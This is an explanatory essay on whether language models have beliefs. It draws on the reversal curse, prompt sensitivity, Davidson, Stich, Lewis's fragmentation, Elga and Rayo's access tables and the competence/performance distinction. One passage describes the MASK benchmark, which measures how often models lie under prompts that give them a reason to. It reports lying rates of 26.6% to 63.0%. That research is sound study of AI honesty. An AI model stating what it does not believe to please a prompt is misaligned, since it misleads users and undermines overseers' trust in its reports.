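# Prompt Sensitivity, Inconsistency and Whether Language Models Have Beliefs

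## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People readily say that a model "knows" a fact or "thinks" that something is so. Philosophers call such statements belief ascriptions. It is disputed whether they are ever literally true of language models, and much of the dispute is about how inconsistently the models answer. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, who Tom Cruise's mother is, and it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it did not name Tom Cruise. Across a long list of celebrities, GPT-4 named the parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough to pass.

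It is unclear whether GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, because it can name her when asked but can't name her son when given her name. A person who had learned the fact could normally answer both questions, and it is odd to say that someone knows whose mother she is if they don't recognize her name. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but such cases are still hard to describe, and the right description depends partly on how the model works and partly on what "believe" and "know" mean.

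### How a model arrives at an answer

A model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it receives is the prompt. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) use the example prompt "The cat sat on the". The model assigns some probability to every token it has, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". The software around the model then picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. Repeating this many times produces an answer.

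The software that runs a language model usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing at random, with more probable tokens drawn more often. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The same model can therefore give two different answers to the same prompt. To avoid this randomness, researchers can use the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they can subtract the score for NO from the score for YES. The result, called the logit margin, shows which answer scored higher and by how much.

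The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. As Millière and Buckner (2026) describe it in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. Posttraining then adjusts them further, so that the model follows instructions and gives the sort of answers that people rate highly. After that the weights stay fixed, and they are the same in every conversation with the model. Any information GPT-4 has about Tom Cruise's mother is a by-product of learning to predict text, since no one enters "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into a database. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that pretraining directly pushes the model towards plausible continuations but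 not towards truth.

A language model converts each token in a prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises that vector through many layers, drawing at each layer on the tokens that came before. The vector at a given layer and word position is called a hidden state. Hidden states last for only one computation, whereas the model's weights persist. To find out what information hidden states carry, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and predicts some property from them, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could predict from its hidden states whether each of the sixty-four squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that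 the model uses it. Millière and Buckner propose testing this by altering the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

A model can draw a fact in its answer from its weights, as a result of training, or from the prompt. The difference matters in the Tom Cruise case because Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 easily reverses a statement given in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts that it has to recall from training. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects these two sources with the old distinction between standing beliefs and current judgments. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. In a neural network, a standing belief of that kind would lie in the weights, while a judgment being actively made would correspond to a pattern of activations.

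It is also unclear what the believer would be. One set of weights serves many conversations, and a user can tell the model something in one that appears in none of the others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list the candidates: the model itself, a single instance of it together with the conversation so far, or something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona. Conflicting answers in two conversations may therefore come from one believer contradicting itself or from two believers with different beliefs.

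### Belief, proposition and knowledge

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. The word implies neither doubt nor deep conviction. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give as examples the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Most beliefs are similarly mundane. Belief can vary in strength. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.25 that it will rain.

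What a person believes is a proposition, which many different sentences can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", which express one proposition in two languages. Two sentences in the same language can also do this, such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise". A believer who understands both sentences in such a pair should therefore normally accept both or neither. A language model, however, starts from tokens, and different sentences are different strings of tokens. Its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will treat sentences with the same meaning alike, so a model that does this has learned to.

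Philosophers disagree about how finely to divide propositions. On one view that Chalmers describes, propositions are structures built out of concepts. On another, they are sets of possible worlds, meaning the ways things could be that would make the sentence true. Someone who holds the first view could argue that "mother" and "son" involve different concepts, so GPT-4 believes one proposition without believing a closely related one. That argument isn't available on the second view, because the two sentences about the Cruise family express practically the same proposition ("son" adds that Cruise is male).

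Knowledge requires more than belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude luck. If William feels sure for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he did not know that it would. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck. For example, someone may mistake a mirage for water, walk over to it and find real water under a rock. Philosophers have proposed many repairs but agreed on none, so a neutral definition can say little more than that knowledge is true belief with some further support.

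What would justify a model's belief depends on the theory of justification. Process reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it was formed by a process that mostly produces true beliefs. This does not require the believer to have experiences or to reflect, so one could at least apply the test to a model's training. In a looser sense, "know" requires no justification at all. To find out how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, a teacher would naturally count those who answer "Vienna", however they came by the answer. People often use "know" in this loose sense when they talk about language models.

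Even in the loose sense, knowledge presupposes belief, so a finding that ruled out belief would normally rule out knowledge too. A few philosophers disagree. Colin Radford (1966) imagined Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets the year of Queen Elizabeth's death right, along with most of the other answers. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Critics usually reply that Albert believes it tacitly or that he does not know it.

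### Three theories of what believing is

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role, so that the system can use it to draw conclusions and make plans. In a language model, they would look for an internal state that represents the fact and helps produce the output. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason as a believer of it would, which includes assenting when asked, drawing the obvious consequences and relying on it in action. They would look at whether the model's responses fit that pattern across a wide range of circumstances, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. Interpretationists, of whom Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour on the assumption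 that it is rational. They would look at whether an observer who ascribes the belief to the model can predict what it will do next.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe in *AI Wellbeing* that interpretationism and the more common forms of dispositionalism do not require a believer to have any particular internal structure. This makes it easier for artificial systems to qualify as believers, but it also means that erratic behaviour counts heavily against belief, because behaviour is nearly the only evidence. Representationalists also consider internal states. If GPT-4 turned out to have an internal state linking Pfeiffer to Cruise, a representationalist could hold that the model has the belief but that something prevents it from expressing it. A representationalist could also deny that a model believes anything, even if it answers every question correctly, because it lacks the right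 kind of state. No theory of belief is generally accepted, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, so competent people can draw different conclusions from the same experiment.

### The findings in dispute and what hangs on them

Four findings account for most of the difficulty in saying that a language model believes something. A model may change its answer when the prompt's wording or format changes but its meaning does not, which is called prompt sensitivity. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to answer "A" when asked who or what B is. This is called the reversal curse, and Berglund and colleagues suspect that it explains the Tom Cruise case. A model may also give the same answer to a question and its negation, as if the "not" were absent. Finally, a probe of the model's hidden states may classify a statement as true or false while the model's output gives the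 opposite verdict.

How we interpret these findings matters for safety testing, because whether a model is lying depends on what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from the model's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. To establish the belief, they ask the model about the matter three times with no pressure to mislead, and if the proposition is binary they add two indirect questions as a check. They then compare the result with what the model says under a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. The ten models in their results table, all from early 2025 or before, lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples.

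Those percentages depend on how inconsistent answers are classified. When a model's unpressured answers disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record that it has "no belief" on the point and don't count anything it then says under pressure as a lie. Their honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model that contradicts itself often enough could therefore score higher than a more consistent model, even if both lie at the same rate when they have a settled view. Someone who thinks the inconsistent model does have beliefs but expresses them badly would want to re-examine the "no belief" cases, and might find lies among them.

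Whether a model believes something also matters to ordinary users. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, to use an example from Ren and colleagues, will name Paris when asked and will also direct a traveller there who wants to reach the capital. One correct answer is then evidence that the model will answer other questions involving the same fact correctly. If the answer depended on the exact wording of the question, it provides little such evidence, and the user has to check each new answer separately. For Smolin and Wilder, the central practical question is whether ascribing beliefs to a model lets an observer predict what it will do in new circumstances.

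There are at least four ways to interpret a model that answers inconsistently, and the Tom Cruise case can illustrate them all. First, GPT-4 may have no belief about who Cruise's mother is, only a tendency to produce her name after certain strings of words. Second, its beliefs may be divided. On this view, called fragmentation, one subject can hold several separate bodies of belief, each active in some situations and not in others, so GPT-4 would draw on the information about the family when Cruise's name comes up but not when his mother's does. Third, GPT-4 may have the whole belief but express it badly, because something goes wrong between what it has stored and what it outputs. Fourth, it may believe the thing to a degree, either because its confidence is middling or because it has only part of the pattern of responses that makes up a full belief. The same interpretation need not apply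 to all four findings. A change of answer after a trivial rewording might be bad expression, and a failure with "not" might be a sign that there was no belief to express.

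## The case that inconsistent answers count against belief

A person who believes that the shop closes at five will hurry at half past four, tell a friend who asks, and see no point in driving there after dinner. No particular form of words sets all this off. A language model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another seems to have nothing that works in this way, and one can turn that observation into an argument:

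1. A belief combines with the believer's other beliefs and shows itself in many situations, whatever words bring the subject up.
2. The model gives the answer that would express the belief under some wordings, and fails to give it under others that mean the same.
3. So the wording explains why the model gives the answer when it does. A belief would have produced it under the other wordings too.
4. The model therefore does not have the belief.

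The argument allows for occasional lapses, since people also forget things and misread questions. It applies only when failures are common and depend so closely on the wording that a belief would be a poor explanation of the successes. It also applies to only one belief at a time. A model might affirm that Paris is the capital of France however anyone asks, and still have no belief about Tom Cruise's mother. Concluding that models have no beliefs at all requires either finding the same fragility almost everywhere or showing that a system needs a good deal of coherence to believe anything.

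### Beliefs that stand alone

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) summarizes Donald Davidson's view that we can make sense of a subject as having beliefs only if those beliefs largely cohere. On this view, an isolated "belief" that did not fit with any others would not be a belief. This is a form of holism, the view that what someone believes on one point depends on what else they believe. Davidson arrived at it by asking how someone could interpret a stranger whose language they do not know. The interpreter knows neither what the stranger's sentences mean nor what she believes, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, which he later divided into two parts, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true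 and that she is largely rational. If she spent all day affirming "It is raining" and denying "Rain is falling", the interpreter would have little reason to think that either sentence expressed a belief about the weather.

However, Davidson only required beliefs to be mostly coherent. In *Rational Animals* he counted a creature with beliefs and desires as rational however contradictory or absurd some of them might be. An interpreter can make sense of an isolated contradiction in someone whose other statements fit together. By that standard, GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would not show that it has no beliefs, because many of its other answers fit together. To show that, its incoherence would have to be so widespread that no interpretation made sense of most of its output.

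The best-known example of a belief losing its connections to other beliefs comes from Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs T, who had worked for Stich's family, was deeply shocked as a young woman by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory, although in Stich's somewhat idealized account her reasoning stayed sharp. Some weeks before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or whether she had died herself. When Stich asked people whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, nearly all said no.

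Stich used the case of Mrs T against theories that identify a belief by what it *would* do in combination with other beliefs, whether or not the person has them. He imagined beliefs as sentences on a small screen in the head. Mrs T's illness has wiped almost everything off the screen except "McKinley was assassinated", but that sentence would still combine with others as it did before, so if someone restored the rest, she would again conclude that McKinley is dead. On such a theory, she still believes that McKinley was assassinated. A representationalist could accept that result and reject the ordinary verdict that she doesn't. Stich was reluctant to rest his case on such intuitions, partly because people's judgments about what someone believes change with how the question is framed.

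Mrs T's trouble also differs from a language model's. She gives the same answer every time but has lost all the beliefs connected to it, whereas GPT-4 can explain what mothers and sons are but fails when the question is reversed. Her case supports the requirement that a belief connect with others, but it has no bearing on changes in wording. Paul, another of Stich's characters, is a closer match. By some accident he has acquired a single sentence from the science of the distant future, "Hydrogen atoms are single-petaled superheterodyning negentropy flowers", and he sometimes asserts it. Stich thought that this hardly counts as a belief. A model could likewise reproduce a sentence from its training text and be unable to do anything else with it, which a few follow-up questions would reveal.

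Most cases are less extreme. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from the one the boy would express in the same words after ten years of studying science. The boy would gradually add related beliefs over those years. So if a belief needs connections to other beliefs, there may be no definite number of connections at which belief begins.

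### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein turn these philosophical demands into conditions that researchers could test. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on it. A researcher can test whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q by offering her a choice between a dollar if P and a dollar if Q, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter a model's hidden states, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what would make an internal representation of truth, something by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, count as belief-like. They set four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

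The first is *accuracy*. On subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the beliefs researchers decode from the representation should mostly be true, because true beliefs are meant to help explain why the model performs so well. *Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be more or less consistent, or to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. They should stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and the method should also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". *Uniformity* requires one way of decoding to work across different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. *Use* requires the model to use the representation as one uses a belief when it produces its output. Suppose researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then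 recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

Prompt sensitivity most directly threatens coherence. Herrmann and Levinstein want to find the same belief whether they test "the cup is to the right of the dog" or "the dog is to the left of the cup", because the two sentences describe one state of affairs. If two such sentences gave very different results, they write, we would not know what the model really believed. The reversal curse threatens coherence for the same reason. Failures with negation also threaten it, because a model that believes a statement should disbelieve its negation. They threaten accuracy too, because a model that affirms both is wrong about one of them. When a probe finds one verdict in the hidden states and the model outputs the opposite, the mismatch puts the use condition in doubt. The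 four findings bear directly on uniformity only if the failures cluster by subject or by type of sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein do mention weak evidence that models represent the truth of affirmative and negative sentences differently.

But these conditions apply to internal representations, while the findings are about answers, except for those on conflicts between probes and outputs. Two wordings might produce the same internal verdict and still lead to different answers. The representation would then be coherent, but the model would not be using it consistently. We can't tell from the answers alone which condition has failed. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation in a model met their conditions, it would probably not be very useful to describe the model as having beliefs. But they allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in *some* sense, even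 without a single belief-like representation.

### True answers that could easily have been false

A separate argument is that even if the model has a belief, it lacks knowledge. A witness might correctly pick the burglar out of a row of photographs, and sincerely believe that he is the man, but she would have picked someone else if the police had laid out the photographs in a different order. Most people would say that she does not know who the burglar is, because she could so easily have been wrong. Epistemologists call a belief safe if the believer could not easily have formed a false one in the same way, and many hold that knowledge requires safety. If a slight rewording of a question would have led a model to a false answer, its true answer looks unsafe.

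A witness might protest that she recognized a suspect's face, but she would have felt just as sure about the wrong man. Similarly, a model's confident tone does not answer the objection that its inconsistent answers count against belief.

This argument is harder to resist than the argument against belief because it doesn't depend on any view about how wide a range of situations a belief must affect behavior in. But it does require that the false answer express a false belief. If the model believes the same thing under both wordings, and the second wording only interferes with how it expresses that belief, then it could not easily have had a false belief and may have the knowledge after all. A missing answer is not enough either, since someone who can't place the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer is ignorant of something but hasn't made a mistake. The rewording must also be slight, because almost anyone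 can give a false answer if the question is confusing enough.

### Doubting the belief and doubting the measurement

When a model's answers disagree, it may have no settled belief, or the questions may be a poor way of finding out what it believes. Keeling and Street (2024) treat these possibilities separately in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They conclude that it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They then argue that even if models do have credences, current methods may fail to track them, so most of what researchers say about a model's confidence could be false.

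One way to estimate a model's credence is to ask it the same question many times and count the answers. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers may infer a credence of about 95%. But the count depends on the temperature and any rule that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, both of which the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that researchers can avoid these distortions by using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full range of tokens. Even then, they see no positive reason to assume that the frequency of an answer matches the model's credence.

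Another method uses the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. One could add up the probabilities of "Yes" and its synonyms, do the same for "No", and calculate

credence = P(yes words) ÷ [P(yes words) + P(no words)].

With 60% on the yes words and 20% on the no words, the credence would be 75%. Keeling and Street object that this calculation ignores words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and that there is no obvious way to include them. "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can also produce different probabilities, although they ask about the same proposition, so basing the credence on just one of them is arbitrary.

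Here prompt sensitivity is evidence against the measurement, and the model may still have the belief. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues use the label "no belief" when a model's answers disagree without any pressure applied. That label covers both models that lack a belief and models whose belief was measured badly. But doubts about the methods don't help defenders of model beliefs much, because they apply to consistent answers too. For instance, a model's uniform answers at temperature zero are not evidence of conviction.

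### Shanahan's caution

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, warns against saying that language models have beliefs, but inconsistency is not his main reason. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks both her friend Bob and BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Shanahan doesn't mind if Alice casually says that they both knew. But Bob, unlike BOT, can change his mind after looking at the world, consulting a book or arguing with someone. The model inside BOT predicts which words are likely to come next, and predicting the word "Burundi" is not the same as knowing where Burundi is.

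Shanahan holds that a system has beliefs about the shared world, in the fullest sense, only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. He says this is a condition for ascribing any beliefs at all, rather than a specific belief. A version of BOT that gave the same answer under every wording would still not meet this condition.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan makes a claim about the use of a word: it is not always appropriate to speak of "belief" in connection with what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a human said the same thing. He rejects the view, which some readers attributed to him, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which is completely passive, although he accepts that it encodes knowledge. With a simple chatbot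 it is natural to speak loosely of beliefs, but the chatbot can't go over to a pot and see whether it is full of water. The need for caution gradually lessens with systems that take in images, systems that can also retrieve web pages or run code, and systems that control a robot or an avatar. Many chatbots now accept images and search the web, so his warning applies to them less strongly than to the simple chatbot.

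### What a lack of robustness can show

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling, Street and a colleague examine what they call the robustness strategy, which argues that a model lacks a mental capacity by showing that its successes don't generalize. They compare such a model to a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other instructors' tests. The tutor will start to wonder whether the student cheated or memorized the answers. Similarly, a model with some capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. When it fails at one, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should lower our credence that the model has it. Their argument is about capacities, but the same reasoning applies to a single belief if we replace tasks with wordings of a question.

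Lowering one's credence that a model has a belief is much weaker than denying that it has one. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone is 50% confident that a model has a certain belief. They expect it to fail one rewording in five if it has the belief, and three in five if it doesn't. If the results are independent, one failure should lower their credence to 25%, and three failures in a row should lower it to under 4%. But if the model failed once and passed nine other rewordings, their credence should be above 99%. A single failure mainly shows that the original correct answer was weaker evidence than it seemed.

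Models can also fail for reasons other than lacking a capacity. They have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which Grzankowski and colleagues attribute to the way a model receives text. The word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model has no direct access to the letters, and the failure is more like a problem with eyesight than with counting. People also make mistakes that depend on wording. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. They are giving a familiar answer to a question that sounds familiar, and no one infers that they have no belief about who built the ark.

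A change in answer when the wording changes therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has no belief. But a defender of the belief can't just say that something must have interfered, because that would excuse any failure. In the strawberry case, the way the software divides words into tokens gives an independent reason to expect errors. For a reworded question, the defender needs a comparable reason, such as an answer format that the model is known to handle badly.

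The sceptic's explanation has to be specific too. If "the wording explains the answer" means only that the model predicts tokens from other tokens, it is true of every answer, including the consistent ones. Grzankowski and colleagues complain that explanations of this sort fit any behaviour in retrospect but predict none. The hypothesis that a model has matched the surface pattern of a familiar question is more useful because it predicts failures when the pattern changes. Such failures are evidence for it, although it is hard to check how familiar a question was when companies keep their training data private.

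Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a catastrophic enough pattern of errors could be strong evidence against a mental state. How bad the pattern has to be depends partly on the theory of belief. A representationalist can weigh wrong answers against evidence from inside the model, but for a dispositionalist, a model that fails under most wordings lacks much of what makes up the belief, whatever caused the failures. Even then, the model may not lack the belief entirely. Eric Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, recognizes cases in between believing and not believing, and defenders of fragmentation would say the belief is active under some wordings and not others.

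## The case that the beliefs are real but divided or badly expressed

A man who gives inconsistent directions may have two pictures of the town in his head and consult different ones at different times, or he may have one accurate picture and a habit of saying "left" when he means "right". We wouldn't conclude in either case that he has no beliefs about where things are. A language model's inconsistent answers might have the same two explanations. The model may have separate bodies of belief that different questions call up, which is known as fragmentation, or it may have a single belief that it sometimes expresses wrongly. These explanations are easy to confuse because both hold that the model has beliefs despite its wrong answers, but they predict wrong answers in different places.

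### Lewis's two pictures of Princeton

The standard example of fragmentation comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis wrote that he had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

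In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how someone would behave if he believed that Nassau Street runs east–west, that the railway runs north–south, and that the two are parallel. Asked for north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. In both places he insists that the street and the railway are parallel. Lewis, who had held these beliefs himself, explained that he never used them all at once. On the street he relied on a picture in which both lines ran east–west, and on the train he relied on one in which both ran north–south. Each picture is consistent, but the two contradict each other.

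Lewis's behaviour fell into two orderly patterns, each of which made sense by itself. Egan argues that this counts against the simpler explanation, that Lewis had one set of beliefs containing a contradiction. A man who thought the layout of Princeton was geometrically impossible might give up or choose directions at random, and it is hard to say what acting on a contradiction would involve. Philosophers have long compared belief to a map by which we steer, but Egan prefers Seth Yalcin's comparison with an atlas, from which we pick different maps on different occasions.

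Egan's other reasons for believing in divided minds involve no contradiction. Lucille can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but when asked whether it was Gretl, she says "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same information. We can't explain her silence if she was confident of the name all along, or her "of course" if she wasn't. In another of Egan's cases, which a friend told him as a true story, a power cut stops the television and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on the computer. The viewer knew that computers need electricity but failed to apply that knowledge. GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is more like these cases than like Lewis's, because the model lacks an answer to one question rather than giving a contrary one.

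A language model could acquire divided beliefs from training text written by people who disagree. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Three types of author contribute to it, and each article reflects the beliefs of the one author who wrote it. A small language model trained on 10,000 such short documents produced samples that contradicted one another, so no coherent set of beliefs fitted all of its output. But some of the imaginary authors were coherent, and a model that learned to write like each of them could be consistent within a document while contradicting itself across documents.

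It is unclear whether such a model would be one divided believer or an imitator of several. Egan raises the same question about people but does not settle it. He suggests that a subject might become so fragmented that we should speak of several subjects, or of none. He also thinks fragmentation is sometimes useful, because keeping beliefs from an unreliable source apart from the rest stops their errors from spreading.

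### Listing information by the question that calls it up

Saying that someone's beliefs are divided explains little unless we also say when each part is active. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose a way to do this. They begin with the reverse phone books that computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, which listed entries by number instead of by name. A reverse phone book contained the same information as an ordinary one, but a hacker who had a number and needed a name could find it in seconds. Information can therefore be immediately available for one purpose and not for another.

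Human recall also depends on the question. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't produce the name. Suppose we describe Jack's mind by listing his beliefs. If the list includes the fact about Ogden, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if it doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that an adequate description has to state what information is available to him under which conditions. They call such a description an access table. Each row pairs a type of situation, which they call an elicitation condition, with the information, true or false, that the subject can use in it.

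Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Ingrid Moe designed the Velm Bridge (both invented), and a researcher asks it four questions. The researcher fills in the table by assuming that the model is trying to answer correctly and working out what information would explain each answer.

| Elicitation condition | The model's answer | Information accessible |
|---|---|---|
| "Who designed the Velm Bridge?" | "Ingrid Moe" | Moe designed the Velm Bridge |
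| "Did Ingrid Moe design the Velm Bridge?" | "Yes" | Moe designed the Velm Bridge |
| "Which bridge did Ingrid Moe design?" | "I don't know" | Nothing relevant |
| A multiple-choice quiz question about the bridge's designer | "Karl Aas" | Aas designed the Velm Bridge |

Only the first and last columns belong to the access table. The answers in the middle are the researcher's evidence for it.

This is more informative than saying that the model has contradictory beliefs about the bridge. Elga and Rayo give the example of a witness who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps the sketch artist draw a fat, beardless man. A second witness does the reverse. Both could be described as believing that the culprit had a beard and believing that he didn't, but a detective who needs to predict what each will do has to know which belief goes with which task. Likewise, a user of the imaginary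 model would want to know that its quiz answers are the ones to distrust.

The rows must not be too narrow, because a table with a separate row for every question would only record what the model has already said. Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be fine enough to account for as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough for the table to remain a reasonably systematic description. Here the researcher could merge the first two rows into one for ordinary questions that mention the bridge. That would commit her to predicting that the model will credit Moe in cases she hasn't tested yet, such as when a user wants a caption for a photograph of the bridge.

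In a later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put a full set of credences in each row. Their rule for rational choice is to do whatever has the highest expected utility according to the credences in the row for the present situation. Suppose the model's credence that Moe designed the bridge is 0.95 in the row for ordinary questions and 0.1 in the row for quizzes, where its credence that Aas designed it is 0.85. If correct answers have higher utility than wrong ones, "Moe" is the rational answer to the ordinary question and "Aas" is the rational answer in the quiz, even though the two rows conflict.

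Elga and Rayo deny that having information in one row of the table is enough for belief. To decide whether the model *believes* that Moe designed the bridge, they would ask whether the table as a whole accounts for enough of what people expect from someone who has that belief. A model that could produce Moe's name only in response to one narrow type of question would probably fall short, so calling a mind fragmented does not by itself show that it has any particular belief.

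### Divisions in behaviour and divisions in storage

Elga and Rayo want to be able to say that two creatures with very different internal workings have the same information available under the same condition, so they do not claim that each row corresponds to a part of the mind. This makes their approach easy to extend to language models. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can use it as it stands, but representationalists will want to know what inside the subject produces the pattern.

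Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, argue that human beliefs are divided among many separate memory stores, which a person can access independently. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. Your mind files the word under the café, so you will recall it faster if someone reminds you of Bar Bert first. Copies of a single belief can sit in several stores. When you learn something new, you normally update only the active store, so an old belief can survive elsewhere. Each store stays consistent, but two stores can contradict each other for years. If both become active at once, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the mind to merge them and delete or isolate the weaker belief.

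On this theory, if a model had two separate records of who designed the Velm Bridge, researchers might be able to alter one and change the model's quiz answers without changing its ordinary ones. An access table alone gives no reason to think this would or wouldn't work. The theory's account of how fragments merge would only partly apply to a model. If a user put the two answers side by side, the model might settle on one for the rest of the conversation, but its weights would stay the same, so the next conversation would begin with the old division.

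Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they don't know how to tell a badly organized store from a bad method of searching it. They see no important difference between having two databases but being able to use only one at a time, and having one database but being able to access only half of it. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, by contrast, treats fragmentation and the processing of representations as distinct explanations of why thinkers can't use everything they have. For the present dispute, it is more useful to ask whether the model was drawing on the information when it settled on its answer. If it wasn't, its beliefs may be fragmented, whatever kept it from using the information. If it was but still produced the wrong words, the problem is in how it expressed its beliefs.

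### One belief and faulty expression

Someone who says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" has made a grammatical mistake, but we still assume she knows English grammar. She made the verb agree with "cabinet", the noun just before it, instead of "keys". Linguists following Noam Chomsky distinguish a speaker's *competence*, her knowledge of the language, from her *performance*, what she says on a given occasion. Performance also depends on her attention, memory and tiredness. A defender of model beliefs can similarly distinguish what the model believes about the Velm Bridge from the answers it produces, which also depend on token sampling, the answer format and other factors.

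A model may say that an event is 60% likely and then turn down a favourable bet on it at 2:1 odds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these conflicting responses can sometimes reflect a single underlying degree of belief that the model converts into numbers differently in different settings.

But one could excuse any failure this way. Bendaña and Mandelbaum make this point about their opponents, who hold that all of a person's beliefs form one consistent web. When someone holds a plain contradiction, these opponents can reply that the human system is competent to remove contradictions but failed to do so this time.

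We can check whether a person's mistake was only a slip, because people make more slips when they are tired and correct them when they hear a recording of what they said. If a model's errors are also slips, removing their supposed cause should remove most of them. For example, if the multiple-choice format prevents a model from expressing its belief about the bridge, its answer should improve when it replies in its own words, and the format should also cause errors about other subjects.

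Performance can also overstate competence. A tourist with a phrasebook can ask for the railway station in perfect Hungarian without knowing the language. A defender who counts every right answer as a sign of the belief and every wrong one as a slip has simply assumed that the model has the belief.

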